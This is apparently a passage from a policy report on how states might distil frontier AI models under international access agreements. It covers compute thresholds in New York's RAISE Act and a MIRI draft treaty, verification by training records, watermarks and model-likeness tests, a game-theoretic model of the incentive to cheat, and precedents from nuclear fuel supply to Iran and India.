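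New York's legislators instead tried regulating distilled models as a class. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

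The act counted only the compute for "the final training run", priced at average American cloud rates. In the worked example, at $2 per GPU hour and the speed DeepSeek reached, fine-tuning the student on the 150 million answers would cost about $360,000, far below the threshold. Pretraining it would cost nearly $10 million. Coverage of the student would therefore have depended on whether its pretraining counted as part of the final run, and a developer that started from a downloaded model could have argued that it did not.

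The definition of distillation left further gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge is arguably not supervised learning. The definition would also exclude a student larger than its teacher, and might exclude one that copied a single skill. The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled a leading model cheaply would have been exempt.

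According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment aligned the definition of a frontier model with California's and removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no provision for counting a teacher's compute toward the student's total. The student in the example, at about a sixteenth of the threshold, would therefore not be a frontier model in New York, however capable it became.

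### A separate cap on post-training

Fine-tuning uses so much less compute than pretraining that a single limit for both will miss it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes separate limits. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and would require states to report any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it began. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training.

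The lower limit was chosen with downloaded models in mind. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, many of them with published weights. Nobody can stop people from using those, but a treaty could stop them from making large modifications, such as training a downloaded model by distillation.

The fine-tuning run in the example would use $2.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which exceeds the cap, but the developers could stay under it by training on 66 million exchanges instead of 150 million. The smaller number is still more than twice what Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba by June 2026. They could also split the work into three runs, since the draft's definitions leave open whether successive runs on one model are added together. About 6.6 million exchanges would fit below the reporting threshold. Careful selection of examples weakens the cap further.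 The longest run by Muennighoff and colleagues used at most about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, a seventh of that threshold.

The cap would have more effect on the reinforcement learning that makes a student's copied skills reliable, which took $4.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP in the example, or 48 times the limit. But it would also affect honest work. Training Llama on a further 200 billion tokens to adapt it to Southeast Asian languages took about $8\times10^{22}$ FLOP by the usual formula. If the agreement allowed the recipient only one run's worth of post-training a year, one such project would use most of it.

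The draft contains a more direct tool, although it was not designed for distillation. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which would also cover data generation. The treaty's technical body could leave training on another model's answers off the list. Unlike a compute limit, this would ban the practice itself, but only in runs large enough to need approval.

### Testing the finished model

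Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The EU uses both measures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also place a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

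Suppose the access agreement lets the recipient's domestic models answer at most 50% of the questions on an agreed test correctly, and the provider's best model answers 65%. If distilling from that model raises a domestic model's score from 40% to 52%, the recipient has breached the agreement, however little compute it used. But on a 100-question test, chance alone can move the score by about 10 points either way. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 2,500 questions, which the examiners would have to keep secret and replace for each round.

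The recipient could also submit a weakened version of its model for testing, or add the forbidden skill afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model in 26 minutes, so a model could pass a test and exceed the limit later the same day. Examiners would need access to the version in use and would have to test it often.

A capability limit treats a recipient that improved its model through its own research the same as one that copied the teacher. That suits an agreement meant to prevent the spread of dangerous skills, but if the signatories only object to copying, it would penalise the recipient's own research. A government with a serious AI programme is unlikely to accept such a limit across all subjects, but limits on a few narrow subjects, such as hacking or biology, seem more negotiable.

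### What chip counts and power use can show

Apart from the capability test, all these rules require someone outside the recipient state to learn what its developers trained and on what data. Inspectors can't learn this about a small run by counting chips. The MIRI draft would require states to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$, on assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning on all 150 million exchanges would take about five and a half months on undeclared chips. Training the same student on 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would take less than a day if each was 5,000 tokens long. At the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining, both runs would take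 about three times as long.

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Power use doesn't help find so few chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so sixteen draw up to about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

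The recipient doesn't need a hidden cluster, because all its declared chips together could finish the fine-tuning run in about 20 hours at full speed. Inspectors might be able to tell training from inference, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips, and the MIRI draft would allow inspectors to slow those links down. But the quota in the example permits training. The recipient's chips perform the same operations whether the text comes from a foreign model or a national archive, so inspectors have to look at the data.

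### Training records

Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to hand over materials including all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute before starting any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could read the data under supervision but not take it away, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

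Finding distilled text in accurate records would be fairly easy. In the example, the teacher's answers make up about 3.6% of the tokens the student trains on. If the documents are of similar length, an inspector who draws 100 at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one of the answers. The inspector could recognise it by comparing it with fingerprints of the answers the provider has sent, if the provider kept them. A provider that had agreed to store only metadata would have no fingerprints to compare.

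Exact matching fails once anybody edits the text. The Shanghai researchers who translated o1's answers before training on them would have defeated it without trying to hide anything. Inspectors could instead ask where each dataset came from and investigate those with no clear origin. This is slow, and many legitimate datasets also have unclear origins.

Compliance is harder to check when records are dishonest. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The paper's methods work with most current ways of training large models. In one, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so it can't try many seeds and pick a convenient one.

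Another method uses temporary overfitting. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than it otherwise would, and the effect then fades. An inspector with copies of the model from different points in training can check whether its predictions for the declared data improved when they should have. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every published attack on an earlier family of methods called proof of learning. But researchers devised these attacks, and a state would have more time and money to invent new ones.

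Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training, which Scher and colleagues list among their verification methods. Suppose the developers divide a run into 200 segments and secretly use the teacher's answers in 20 of them. If an inspector reruns 10 random segments, the chance of including at least one of those 20 is about 65%, and with 30 segments it is about 96%. Rerunning 30 segments of the fine-tuning run takes $3.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which a joint body could supply. The inspector must tolerate small differences, because chips don't always round numbers the same way, and a careful cheat would try to stay within the tolerance.

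Even a perfect proof shows only which text the developers used. If a domestic model had first reworded the teacher's answers, the records would truthfully list the reworded text as that model's output. An inspector would then have to examine how that model got its material, and do the same for any earlier models in the chain.

These tools are also some way from routine use. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues said research on verifying AI activity was at an early stage. They propose keeping inspectors at data centres because today's chips lack the security features needed for remote checks. They cite an estimate that developing these features would take two to five years.

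### Traces of watermarked answers

A provider could instead mark its answers so that a student model trained on them carries a trace. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured words.

Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark, so a tester can tell with high confidence that its developers used such text. They found that detection without a watermark was difficult in the most realistic conditions.

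The test is a matter of counting. If a fraction $\gamma$ of words would be favoured by chance, and a model writes $n$ words of which $g$ are favoured, then

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}}$$

shows how far the result is from chance. Suppose that $\gamma$ is one half and the student uses favoured words 51% of the time. After 62,500 words $z$ reaches 5, which an unmarked model would reach by luck about once in 3.5 million tests. The calculation treats each word as independent, so testers have to remove repeated phrases. They also need to query the student freely, and a student with a fainter trace would have to write far more text.

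The false alarm rate is therefore very low, but a positive result may have an innocent cause. If 100 million people use the provider's model every day, watermarked text will soon be common in the recipient's websites, newspapers and official documents. Developers who pretrain on the national web would pick up the trace without deliberately collecting the model's answers for training. DeepSeek gave much the same explanation for any AI-generated text in V3's training data.

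A separate key for each account would help show whose answers the student had learned from. If the student carried traces of ten university accounts that had requested mathematical proofs all month, ordinary web pages would be an unlikely source. The tester would have to try every key, and with 164,000 accounts that would require a stricter threshold for a match. At $z=5$, the chance of any false match across all the accounts is about 5%.

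The watermark is also weakest in code and proofs, the material distillers want most. The model often has only one correct option at each step, compared with many in an essay, so it has little room to favor some words over others. Rewording the answers would weaken the trace further. The provider would have to watermark everything it sends to the recipient from the first day, since it can't mark answers the recipient already has.

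### Likeness between models

Even without a watermark, a tester can compare the student's behaviour with the teacher's. Imitation sometimes leaves obvious signs, such as the habit of answering in lists that the 2023 students picked up from ChatGPT. But style is easy to change, and later reinforcement learning would probably change it even if nobody intended that.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of distillation than shared style, but the test needs a good set of comparison models, because unrelated models also share mistakes. They are trained on much of the same web text, and some wrong answers are plausible to almost any model. Suppose a student and its teacher both get the same 300 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would choose the same wrong option about 100 times, and chance would rarely add more than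 16 or so. A student that matched the teacher 160 times would look suspicious by that standard, but if an unrelated model matched the teacher 150 times, the student's extra 10 matches would be well within chance. The comparison models must certainly never have learned from the teacher, and with so much AI-written text online, there may soon be none that qualify.

When few models break the rules, even a modest error rate can make false accusations as common as correct ones. If inspectors test 500 models a year, 5 of which broke the rules, a test that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest models would produce four correct accusations and about five false ones. A positive result on a likeness test could justify asking to see a developer's training records, but suspending a state's access on that basis alone would be reckless.

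### Models that inspectors never see

All these tests need a model to examine, and a state that distilled in secret would presumably keep the resulting model secret too. To find hidden projects, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protection. They think this can work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their treaty would restrict. Distillation takes far fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, and the skills it needs are more common, so inspectors would have more people to interview.

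The provider's query records could help inspectors check compliance. If the records show that a university collected 10 million graded solutions in a month, and the recipient has declared no training run that used them, inspectors would know which department to visit and what to ask for. The recipient could answer that the solutions were for a study of the model, and sometimes that would be true.

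## Terms of an access offer and the incentive to cheat

Monitoring and inspections deter distillation only if a recipient that gets caught loses something it wants to keep. Under a model-access offer, that is mainly the access. Whether the recipient cheats therefore depends on how much it values access and how well it could manage with a distilled copy after being cut off.

### The recipient's choice as a repeated game

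A simple game with invented values illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the agreement has no end date, and each year the recipient either complies or distils. A year of access is worth $v$. Holding a distilled model while access lasts adds $b$ a year, perhaps because ministries can use it for work they would never send abroad. Each year the recipient distils, the provider detects it with probability $p$ and ends access for good. After that, the recipient still has the distilled model, which is then worth $s$ a year. The discount factor $d$ is today's value of a benefit worth 1 next year.

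A recipient that always complies gets

$$V_C = v + dv + d^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-d}$$

A recipient that distils gets $v+b$ this year. Next year it either has only its copy or faces the same situation again:

$$V_D = v + b + d\left[\,p\,\frac{s}{1-d} + (1-p)\,V_D\right]$$

Solving for $V_D$ gives

$$V_D = \frac{v + b + \dfrac{dps}{1-d}}{1-d+dp}$$

The recipient complies if $V_C \ge V_D$. Multiplying both sides by $(1-d)(1-d+dp)$ turns this into

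$$v(1-d) + dpv \;\ge\; (1-d)v + (1-d)b + dps$$

The term $v(1-d)$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$d\,p\,(v-s) \;\ge\; (1-d)\,b$$

If we divide both sides by $1-d$, the right side is this year's gain from distilling, and the left side is the expected loss in all later years from getting caught now.

| Case | $dp(v-s)$ | $(1-d)b$ | Recipient's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: $d=0.9$, $p=0.3$, $v=10$, $s=6$, $b=5$ | 1.08 | 0.50 | comply |
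| Better copy: $s=9$ | 0.27 | 0.50 | distil |
| Better copy and stronger detection: $s=9$, $p=0.6$ | 0.54 | 0.50 | comply |
| Better copy that loses 30% of its value each year after cut-off | 2.04 | 0.50 | comply |
| Base case with a short-sighted government: $d=0.7$ | 0.84 | 1.50 | distil |

In the base case, complying is worth 100 in total and distilling about 84. With the better copy, distilling is worth about 106. If the copy were as good as the access, so that $s = v$, detection would not deter the recipient, however likely it was.

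A copy that is worth 9 in its first year and loses 30% of its value each year after that has the same total value as one worth a constant 2.4 a year. Rapid progress at the frontier therefore helps the provider by strengthening the threat of cut-off. But a copy that translates contracts well will still do so in five years. A copy loses value mainly in uses where the recipient competes with people who have newer models.

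The probability $p$ must also account for the provider's willingness to act. A provider that catches every campaign but ends access in only one case in ten has a $p$ of at most 0.1, so even the base-case recipient would distil.

The game assumes that the recipient risks detection in every year that it holds a copy. If it could collect the answers in a single year and be safe afterwards, the condition would become

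$$d\,p\,(v-s) \;\ge\; (1-dp)\,b$$

and the base-case recipient would distil, since 1.08 is well below 3.65. Inspections of models and training records help here because they can uncover an old collection. The ageing of the copy helps too, since a recipient that wants to stay current has to collect from each new teacher and run the risk again.

### What the terms do to the temptation

Output restrictions lower $s$ by making the distilled copy worse, but they also lower $v$, so they help only when $s$ falls by more than $v$. Suppose $s$ is 9 and the provider hides the model's reasoning, which cuts $s$ to 7.5 and $v$ to 9.5. The gap widens from 1 to 2, the left side rises to 0.54, and the recipient complies. If the provider then also refuses most scientific and engineering work, $s$ might fall to 5 and $v$ to 6. The gap returns to 1 and the recipient distils again. With $v$ at 6, access may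 also be worth less than the chips the recipient gave up for it, in which case the recipient would have been better off declining the offer.

Whether the quota survives a cut-off matters at least as much. If the quota lapses with the access, $s$ includes the value of the chips that the recipient is then allowed to buy. With chips worth 5 a year and a copy worth 4, $s$ is 9 and the recipient distils, although it would not have done so for the copy alone. The threat of a cut-off is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because buying and installing the chips would take time. If the quota stayed in force after a cut-off, $s$ would be only 4, but few governments would sign an agreement that could leave them with neither the chips nor the model.

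The signatories could also add a penalty unrelated to the model. Scholefield and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU's internal market, and suggest that a similar rule adopted by the US and China would strongly encourage other states to join. If a recipient caught distilling also lost trade worth 1 a year, the left side in the better-copy case would double to 0.54, just enough to deter distillation.

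Fear of an arbitrary cut-off works against all this, because a distilled copy is insurance against losing access for no good reason. Suppose that in any year there is a further probability $q$ that the provider ends access whatever the recipient has done. A compliant recipient is then left with nothing, and one that distilled has its copy. The value of complying falls to $V_C = v/(1-d(1-q))$. Writing $S = s/(1-d)$ for the total value of the copy after a cut-off, the condition becomes

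$$d\,p\,(V_C - S) \;\ge\; b + d\,q\,S$$

The last term is the insurance value of the copy, and it has the same effect as a larger $b$. When $q$ is zero, the condition reduces to the original one. In the base case, the recipient still complies when $q$ is 2% (6.7 against 6.1) but distils when $q$ is 3% (5.1 against 6.6). So a small risk of unfair treatment can outweigh a fairly good chance of detection.

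A careless response to alarms would create a far larger risk than 3%. If access were cut off at the first alarm, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% a week would give an honest recipient about a 41% chance of losing its access within a year. Warnings, explanations and review by a joint body therefore protect honest recipients and make compliance a better choice.

A long notice period might also help, but it would give the recipient time to collect exchanges with the model for distillation. At the average rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, the recipient could collect about 290 million in six months. The provider could instead keep the existing model available during a dispute and withhold only new models.

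Recipients have reason to doubt promises of continued access. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that international commitments often lack robust enforcement, and give foreign aid as an example. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

A recipient that controls something the provider needs could respond to an arbitrary cut-off by withholding it. Belfield notes that American allies control much of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML, and that this gives them leverage in a joint project. Most states that would want a model-access offer have no comparable leverage.

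### Forms the offer could take

Dennis and colleagues distinguish access through finished applications, through an API and through published weights. A treaty could also offer an older model, allow its use only in certain fields or let a national body host the model.

| Form of offer | Value to the recipient | What a distiller could get | What a cut-off takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Low to moderate: only the tasks the provider built for | Examples of those tasks | The service |
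| Raw API access | High: local firms can build their own products | Answers on any permitted subject | The service and all later models |
| A model some months behind the frontier | High only if nothing as good is free to download | Skills of the older model | The service and later updates |
| Access limited to fields such as medicine | High in those fields, none elsewhere | Answers in those fields, and perhaps some general reasoning | The service in those fields |
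| National hosting | High: faster and more private | Answers the provider never sees, and possibly the weights | Later models, and the current one if the host obeys |
| Transfer of weights | High, if the recipient has chips to run the model | The model itself | Later models only |

A finished application might identify crop diseases from farmers' photographs. A distiller could save the photographs and diagnoses and train a small model to do the same, but would learn little else. Dennis and colleagues think that narrow applications in health, farming and public services raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose systems, and they recommend that governments and companies start with the narrow ones. In return for giving up chips, though, a set of applications looks like a poor offer, because the provider decides what the recipient's economy may use AI for. A general chat assistant is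 also an application, but a distiller could learn nearly as much from it as from the API.

Raw API access is worth more because local developers can build on it, but its value also depends on price. According to Dennis and colleagues, a month of moderate use of a leading model (a million tokens in and a million out) cost about $18 in early 2025, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, so some recipients would benefit more from cables and power stations than from a larger token allowance.

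An older model limits what a distiller can copy but could still be valuable. Under the earlier assumptions, a recipient with a tenth of the provider's compute would trail by about 30 months, so a 12-month-old model would save it 18 months. But by Mozilla's estimate, open-weight models were only three to six months behind the leaders in September 2026. A recipient offered a model older than that could download one as good, and would gain only the use of the provider's chips. Belfield expects allies in a joint Western project to accept an arrangement similar to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which partner countries have limited access and the US gets the advanced capabilities first.

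Limiting model access to medical uses would be less safe than it sounds, because a question about how a virus enters human cells may come from a doctor or from somebody designing a weapon, and the provider would have to decide which. Dennis and colleagues think excluding the capabilities most relevant to national security could be hard to implement and might leave recipients with limited benefits. Field limits probably work best combined with an older general model, so that the recipient's hospitals use the newest model and everyone else uses one a few months old.

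National hosting and the transfer of weights give the recipient more privacy and weaken the provider's control. In the game, a state that holds the weights has an $s$ close to $v$ from the first day, so it doesn't need to distil, and a cut-off would deny it only later models. These offers may also be worth less than they appear if the recipient is under a strict quota, because it has to run the model on its own chips. Serving a whole population that way could take more than the entire quota, so the agreement would have to exempt this use from the quota or include extra machines.

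API access to a model close to the frontier, with narrower access to the newest one, therefore seems the most workable form of offer. The provider can still withdraw it, and it doesn't use the recipient's chips. But it also leaves the recipient most exposed to an arbitrary cut-off.

### Nuclear fuel as a precedent

States have traded supply for restraint before, in nuclear energy. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a state that can enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. A supplier can reduce the buyer's civilian need for enrichment by selling it fuel. The supplier may also ask for the used fuel back, because it contains plutonium that can be separated and used in a bomb.

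Russia's arrangement with Iran for the Bushehr reactor had both features. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* reports that the two countries signed agreements on fuel supply and return in early 2005, after Iran's reluctance to return used fuel without payment had delayed them for two years. The US then dropped its long opposition to the plant, according to Crail's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*. When the first fuel arrived in December 2007, President George W. Bush said Iran no longer needed to enrich uranium itself, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*.

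Iran kept enriching uranium, saying it needed a secure long-term supply for Bushehr and other reactors it planned to build. Diplomatic sources told Arms Control Today, the magazine that published Crail's article, that Moscow had delayed construction partly to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, though Russian officials blamed technical and financial problems. If the diplomats were right, Russia had given Iran a good reason not to rely on it. But Iran may have wanted the option of a bomb whatever Russia did. The US State Department found that Iran had violated its commitment not to seek nuclear weapons, at least in the past. Because Iran may have had both motives, this case can't show how much a more dependable supplier would have helped.

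The return clause also failed. Russia promised in 2005 to take back the spent fuel but never did, Sokolski writes in *Missing from US-Iran talks* (2026). In April 2026 the head of Russia's state nuclear company said that 210 tonnes of it were at the plant, The Moscow Times (2026) reports. Sokolski estimates that the spent fuel contains enough plutonium for more than 200 bombs. *Beyond alarmism* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), a reply to Sokolski, rejects his presentation of the fuel as an imminent threat. Crail's account gives the reply some support, since a reactor of this type doesn't normally produce plutonium suited to weapons, and Iran was not known to have a plant for separating it. Still, the clause that everyone regarded as the safeguard went unfulfilled for two decades, even though spent fuel is heavy and easy to count.

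India's first nuclear test is the clearest case of a recipient using peaceful assistance for another purpose. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the US supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, and most of the plutonium came from CIRUS, according to the Nuclear Museum. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) recounts that India called the device peaceful.

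The dispute over the word "peaceful" was already years old. The US had told India in 1970 that it would not regard any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful research, as Schneider recalled in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable written after the test. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards in Canada's agreement as minimal, leaving India wide scope to use the spent fuel for explosives. The reactor ran until 2010, 36 years after the test. The drafters of an access agreement would face a similar problem with the word "training". If the agreement does not specify whether the recipient may use the model's answers to test, filter or grade another model's work, the recipient will probably interpret it in its own favor.

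Schneider's cable also cites a 1972 opinion by Canada's nuclear regulator that enough material for a first device could easily be diverted and passed off as scrap or processing losses. Distillation is similarly easy to hide in a compute account, where the permitted error can be larger than the whole fine-tuning run.

In other respects, text is much harder to control than fuel. At roughly four characters per token, the 150 million exchanges in the worked example would take up about three terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A recipient that returned the drive could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Fine-tuning a model takes a modest number of ordinary AI chips, whereas turning spent fuel into bomb material requires a specialised plant. A distilled model also keeps working after access to its teacher model ends, unlike a reactor, which stops without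 new fuel.

Critics of the Bushehr deal feared that Iran would build up its nuclear industry, then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and process the spent fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant*. Similarly, if an access agreement forbade training on the model's answers but not storing them, the recipient could save every answer for years without breaking any rule, then start training on the day it left. The agreement could require users to delete conversations after a fixed time, but hospitals and courts have good reasons to keep theirs.

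### Whether the trade is worth making

Some people would refuse the trade because they think distillation would undo the effect of the smaller quota. The strongest recent support for this view is The Business Times' report that safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese AI development, though the report relies on unnamed sources. If answers collected through false accounts helped that much, a state with permission to query the model might gain more.

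The same article also supports the opposite view, that leakage is tolerable because pretraining and inference still need chips. Moonshot allegedly distilled on a large scale, yet it still expects long delays if it loses its rented chips abroad. That is more reassuring if the provider state mainly wants to stay ahead than if it wants to keep a particular capability out of other hands. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a large advantage in fields such as biotechnology, where a better model might not protect anyone from an attacker using a worse one.

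Others favour the trade because they expect governments with access to be less interested in building their own models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. He cites an American prosecution over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He thinks subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep more of the activity where auditors can see it, though determined evaders would still go elsewhere. Nuclear energy offers some support for this, because most countries with power reactors buy enriched uranium abroad and have never built enrichment plants. Iran, however, enriched uranium even though Russia supplied the fuel for its Bushehr reactor. Access would probably satisfy a government that wants the benefits of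 AI, but not one that wants to control the technology.

For recipients, the strongest objection is dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe how a provider state could offer generous terms at first and then, once the recipient's public services rely on its model, threaten to withdraw it unless the recipient adopts certain policies. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but left lasting and increasingly contentious inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that cheap API access only moves dependence from hardware to foreign platforms. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for access schemes that do not rely too heavily on control by the US or China.

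A provider could reply that a state with few chips will depend on somebody anyway, as most states do today. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer AI chips. But a state that signs the agreement also gives up some of its means of ending that dependence later, so it can reasonably ask for more than an ordinary customer gets.

One possible safeguard is to deposit the weights of a slightly older model with a neutral body, which would release them if the provider ended access without a finding of cheating. If, in the game, this fallback is worth as much to a compliant recipient as a distilled copy, the copy has no insurance value, and the base-case recipient complies even at a 10% annual risk of an arbitrary cut-off (5.7 against 5.0). The recipient would need enough chips to run the model. The neutral body would need security good enough to keep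 the weights from thieves, and it would have to judge whether a cut-off was justified, quite possibly while the two governments were publicly accusing each other of bad faith.
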